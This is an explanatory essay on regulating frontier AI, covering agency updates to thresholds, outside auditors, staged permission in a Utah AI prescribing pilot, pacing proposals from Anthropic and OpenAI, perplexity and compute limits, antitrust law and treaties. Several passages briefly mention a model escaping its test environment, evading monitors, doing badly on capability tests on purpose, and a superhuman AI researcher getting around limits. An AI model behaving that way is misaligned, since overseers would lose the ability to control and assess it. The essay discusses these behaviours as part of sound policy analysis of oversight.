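Legislatures can reduce future lag by deciding in advance how a rule will change, for example by letting an agency update it. The European Commission can alter the AI Act's training threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can treat a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if it is capable enough. Early drafts of California's SB 53 let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final version only asks the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the legislature still has to pass them.

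The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the training threshold needs attention because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. A model can therefore be more capable than any before it and still fall below the threshold. Even the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a defence of the law from a free-market think tank, says the law's value depends on whether California keeps the definition up to date.

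American agencies have also become weaker. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws and has allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies. Congress can respond by writing more detailed duties into statutes, but detailed statutes go out of date faster.

A capability trigger avoids some of this trouble. Lawmakers decide in advance which safeguards will apply once a model can do something dangerous. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Technical and security agencies would have six months to publish the standards. After that, the safeguards for a level would apply when a model reached it,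 without anyone having to draft new standards or pass a new law.

A trigger fails if unreliable tests miss the dangerous capability. Developers also have a reason to test less thoroughly when a high score means extra duties. An outside tester would remove that conflict of interest, but the tests could still be unreliable.

Legislators can also set a strict default that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline. In 1984 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency was late, companies could no longer bury untreated waste. The agency finished the last set of standards in May 1990, when the final ban was due. Kornbluh wants Congress to use the same method for AI.

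The EU postponed duties because its standards were late, which rewarded companies that disliked the duties. A strict default that applies when standards are late gives those companies a reason to help finish the standards. But a default that Congress writes years in advance may not fit the technology, and that risk is greater for AI than it was for hazardous waste, which was more predictable. For AI, a safer default would be temporary and easy to lift, such as a required month of outside testing that applies only until the agency publishes its own standard.

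Government testing institutes shorten a different part of the lag, the time it takes officials to notice a risk. America's testing centre, in the Commerce Department, has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Kornbluh. The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. The centre's testing is also voluntary, so developers can influence what it finds by limiting its access.

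Private regulators could add staff and expertise that governments lack. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, independent organisations would do the testing. An expert report commissioned by Newsom proposes that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers, and that developers prove they can shut a model down. But auditors could compete for customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

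An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to reduce this danger. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

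The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI model. But the experiment is direct evidence that inspectors behave differently when the companies they inspect don't choose and pay them. That supports assigning testers to AI developers, which Kornbluh reports the SAFE AI Act would do.

### Permission in stages

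Regulators can also let a company use a new system on a small scale and give it more freedom as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

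| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Review decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Check a sample every week |

A 2024 Utah law lets the state agree with a company to relax particular rules during a trial, so the state didn't need a new statute for acne prescriptions. The trial's conditions therefore took effect the day the product launched, with no regulatory lag. They loosen as more patients are treated, so a company can't reach the next stage just by waiting.

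The number of patients in each stage limits which problems it can reveal. If doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would make no serious errors in 100 patients about 5% of the time. If they find none among the first 500, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. A problem that affects one patient in 2,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing among the first 500. This is probably good enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause a rash that the patient notices and the company can stop.

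The same method suits many uses of frontier models. A developer could first test a new model in a sealed environment, then give it to a few hundred supervised users, and release it more widely only if it behaves well. OpenAI found new failures in its long-running model through limited internal use, so early, limited use can catch problems that tests miss.

A model's safe record with its first users offers much less reassurance about catastrophes. If one user in ten million would try to make a biological weapon, 500 safe users would be almost no evidence about the next ten million. Errors in medicine also tend to harm one patient at a time, while a single escape by a model could harm thousands of people. For such dangers, regulators would need evidence about what the model can do, because its record would be too short.

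Updates cause another difficulty, because if a company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the earlier record describes a different system. Sending every small change back to the first stage would discourage companies from fixing mistakes, but a major replacement that kept its predecessor's permission would skip the earlier stages. A regulator could restart the stages only when a new model performs noticeably differently on a fixed set of cases.

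Utah negotiates the pilot's conditions with each company, so they aren't a common rule. Another company can ask for a shorter period of supervision, and another state can offer one to attract business, as Arizona did with Uber's cars. A national version would need the same published stages for every company to avoid a race between states.

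## Agreements to limit the speed of development

Supervising a new model in stages controls how widely a company can use it, but the company can still train the next one as fast as it likes. In 2026, several frontier developers said they wanted limits on the speed of development. The SAFE AI Act is the only serious bill in Congress that would let regulators impose such limits, so most of the detailed ideas have come from companies and researchers.

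A limit on AI development needs a quantity that others can measure, a maximum allowed amount, independent people to measure it, and a penalty that makes a developer lose more than it gains by breaking the limit. Proposals so far describe the quantity much more clearly than who would measure it or what the penalty would be.

### The proposals of 2026

Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build even better ones. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in response. Fudan University in Shanghai has summarised a proposal of this kind, in which frontier laboratories in several countries would stop together, and only if they could verify that the others had stopped, because a laboratory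 that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that in July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Dario Amodei among them, along with chief scientists and co-founders. Fudenberg and Koh report that by late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed what appears to be the same letter.

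The signatories mainly asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Lifland and colleagues). This was a fairly modest request, because a government could support that effort without ever slowing anyone down.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first step at once by granting evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

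Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether Amodei had changed his doctrine. The change is only partial. He now wants AI development to go more slowly, but he still rejects a pause, as he did before the Senate in 2023, and calls it "infeasible and undesirable".

The second essay, of 30 November, outlines a law that would require developers to submit to outside testing, admit evaluators, and assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block both releases and internal training. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, which is the most specific speed limit any frontier developer has put forward. A government agency could then extend the wait.

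During that time, researchers would have to keep using older models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 60 to 90 days behind has a time horizon 32% to 43% shorter. The wait would therefore slow research somewhat and give people a chance to study each model before researchers used it to help design its successor.

A developer might avoid the waiting period by improving its model in many small steps, none of which counts as "significant". Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach because the forbidden use happens inside the company. Whether the waiting period works therefore depends heavily on the evaluators and on whether they can see which model a research team is using.

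OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

| | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's evolving limits |
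|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
| Level | 60 to 90 days at first | None yet |
| Who checks | Evaluators inside each company, under a government agency | Nobody named |
| Penalty for a breach | Government could block training or release | None named |

The two proposals partly reflect different fears. Amodei mainly wants time to make AI safe. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Anyone who shares that fear would want some limit to remain even after safety researchers had succeeded.

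### Safety cases

OpenAI's demand for proof of safeguards resembles a safety-case regime, in which a developer must convince outside reviewers that its model is safe. British regulators have long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms.

A regulator would set a capability threshold, such as the ability to do most AI research without help. Before training or using a model beyond that threshold, a developer would have to argue, for example, that the model could not get out of its test environment, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that thieves could not steal it. Outside reviewers would look for flaws in the argument. If they found a serious one, the developer would have to wait until it had better evidence.

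This regime is attractive because nobody has to guess how many months safety research needs. A developer can move on as soon as it solves the safety problem, but must stay where it is until then. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the regime would hold capabilities at the safety threshold however fast that threshold moved.

The AI Futures Project for now opposes using this design to set the pace, because it expects reviewers to give in to pressure. Lifland accepts that the government should still have the power to block a model. He expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he prefers them to letting companies judge their own risks. To set the pace, the project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, which can be measured.

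### Perplexity as a yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by a different quantity, perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

Suppose two models predict each of the last three words of a sentence. The table gives the probability each model assigned to the actual word.

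| | First word | Second word | Third word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 4 |
| Model B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 2 |

To get the perplexity, we multiply the probabilities, take the cube root because there are three words, and divide 1 by the result. Model A's probabilities multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B's perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 for Model A and 0.69 for Model B.

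Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. If so, perplexity measures the source of progress more directly than exam results do. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they would help competitors.

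Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His most important objection is that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

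Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to every word containing it. If the test text includes one such word, the product of the word probabilities is zero and the perplexity is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable.

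An auditor would notice that trick, but a subtler version could work. Suppose a developer trains its model to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one in four. The model's perplexity rises by about 13%, which could keep it within a limit. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out any hidden ability. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was cheating or just research.

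Kaplan also worries that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen speed limit could therefore make models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

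Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for frontier developers, a one-year freeze on perplexity would still allow about six months of ordinary progress. The true figure could well be higher, because developers under a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Ivanov is unsure whether results from open-weight models apply to closed frontier models.

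Larsen and colleagues worry less about measurement than about today's pretrained models, which they think may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then find ways to build smarter systems despite the limit.

They also warn of an "overhang", meaning progress that developers have discovered but not yet used. If researchers keep finding better methods while a limit is in force, a company that breaks the limit or a rival that steals the methods could quickly catch up with the old trend. The same jump could happen if governments suddenly relaxed the limit.

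They still support a perplexity limit, provided an independent body judges compliance. An overhang does more harm than good only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and governments could prevent much of the burst by lifting the limit gradually. Kaplan would keep perplexity but add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would cover the gap he identified, though a developer could also train a model to do badly on capability tests.

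### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to check than a model's perplexity. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. A regulator can also limit computing power before training begins, whereas nobody knows a model's perplexity for certain until the model can be tested. Faking a shortage of chips is also much harder than faking a bad test score.

Compute thresholds can become outdated because developers keep learning to train more capable models with less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet they would apparently fall below the training thresholds in California's and New York's laws, which lawmakers meant to cover such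 models.

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples annually, then after two years 10²⁶ operations will produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ at the start. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities constant. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR's Tenobrus, who for this reason thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power alone, but doubted that it was exactly right.

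The AI Futures Project's preferred limit avoids part of the problem because it covers all the computing power a company uses for AI research and development, not just one large training run. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so limiting their experiments also slows gains in efficiency.

But an inspector would have to tell research apart from ordinary business, and a chip answering a customer's question may be running the same software as one producing training data for the next model. Another weakness, which Larsen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a company could switch its chips back to research as soon as the limit ended, causing a sudden spike in progress. Governments could reduce that danger by raising the limit in small steps.

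### What one company can do alone

A company can slow its own development without a treaty or statute. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

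Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

The two figures measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, but Anthropic's researchers did not stop working. They could still test methods at a smaller scale and improve existing models with reinforcement learning, and the postponed run can use what they learn in the meantime.

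A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a six-week delay can set a company back by only a few days. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does. If the company gets it 42 days late, it loses 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be much larger if the new model doubled the speed of research, so delays may matter more as AI takes over more of the work.

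Anthropic said the delay was for security and alignment. Six weeks of work on those could prevent a theft or an accident, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. A six-week delay can also be a real commercial sacrifice when a rival is three months behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may slow it more than the late start.

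Anthropic also promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of different waits if they applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Median delay to AI that equals the best human AI researchers | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
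| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The wait slows development more than a single late training run would because it applies to every new model. A late model also delays the models it would have helped to build, which is probably why the second milestone slips by more than the first. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, and he stresses that the estimates are uncertain.

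A longer wait uses up more of a company's lead, so few companies would accept one unless their rivals had to wait too. Constantin reports that OpenAI has complained of the same problem, noting that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

### Antitrust law

Companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Customers usually lose when rivals agree to hold back better products. Felstead warned in June that the law might therefore prevent frontier developers from agreeing to pause.

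Under US antitrust law, good intentions are a weak defence for agreements that limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding in effect that only Congress can decide that competition is too dangerous.

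In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement limited a technology rather than prices, so it resembles an agreement to slow AI development more closely than price fixing does. AI developers would be trying to limit a danger rather than withhold a public benefit, but a court would still have to decide whether the danger justified their agreement.

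A company may lawfully slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. But independent action can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that developers could adopt individually, yet they would share the same limits and would have to discuss where to set them.

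To reduce the legal risk of safety talks between AI companies, the government could exempt them from antitrust law or publish guidance on what the law already allows. An exemption might also shield price-fixing, since executives who can lawfully meet to discuss delaying a model could also discuss what to charge for it. Guidance can describe which conversations are acceptable while leaving the law in force. In 2014, for example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

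But guidance only shows how the agencies intend to use their own powers. It doesn't bind judges, and it can't stop customers from suing. It may be enough for companies that want to share test results, but a company that agreed with its rivals to delay a valuable product would still take a considerable legal risk. A statute that set the speed limit itself would avoid this risk, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal.

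### Agreements between countries

An American statute would not bind Chinese developers. This matters less if safety work needs only a few extra months, because the United States can delay by that long and still be ahead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A waiting period that delayed the most capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

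Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, far more than any American lead could provide. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can make AI safe. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which diplomacy can't settle.

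Any treaty would need a limit that each country could check on the other. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, they limited launchers rather than warheads, partly because satellites could count launchers. The closest equivalent in AI is the data centre. Large ones are hard to hide because they use a lot of land and electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

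But satellites can't show what the chips are doing. A chip such as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. About 29,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, using about 40 megawatts. The largest data centres hold several hundred thousand chips, so a country could hide a run of that size in one that mostly serves customers. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that such a run can produce a frontier model.

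Inspectors inside the data centres could learn more, but each government would worry that they were spies. A perplexity limit would be harder still to check, since a country could submit its weaker models for testing and keep its best one secret. A limit on better training methods may be the hardest to verify, because a researcher can carry a method abroad in a notebook.

The United States and China are a long way from agreeing to limit the speed of AI development. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has called for more international cooperation and proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, but it was not offering to slow its own developers. The most concrete step Amodei could point to in November 2026 was the White House's move to set up a hotline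 with China for reporting AI incidents.

A hotline could help two governments agree to limit AI development, though it would not impose any limits itself. Each government would learn of accidents in the other country, and officials would get used to talking about them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit missiles, but AI may advance too quickly for governments to take that long.

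Other governments have tried to start talks. According to VandeHei and Allen, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. Almost any government could agree to that principle, since it sets no limit on how much a country may build.

### Would limits protect the leaders?

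Many critics think the companies asking for limits are mainly protecting themselves. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* suggests it is convenient for Amodei that acting on his fears would crush his competition.

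Critics who want stricter control of AI companies are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, or that Amodei should have so much power.

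Sacks's objection is a good argument against applying every part of Amodei's plan to every developer. It is a much weaker argument against the speed limit, because a waiting period for frontier models would not affect a business that adapts a small model to sort invoices. VandeHei and Allen note that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This danger is a reason for some rules on small models, but those rules don't have to limit the speed of development.

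A limit on capability could even help companies that are behind, because a leader that has already reached the limit has to stop while its rivals catch up. But a new company with a better method could not overtake the leader, and the established companies could spend less on research and keep more of their revenue. Regulators could check for this by tracking whether prices and profits rise after a limit takes effect.

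The AI Daily Brief reports another complaint about the July letter, that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Each company could stop, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that one can at least slow down. But a company that stops or slows down alone gives up its lead without stopping its rivals, and one that arranges a joint delay may end up in court. So a company could want a law out of sincere concern, self-interest or both. A better test of sincerity is whether it supports a limit that would apply to its own next model.
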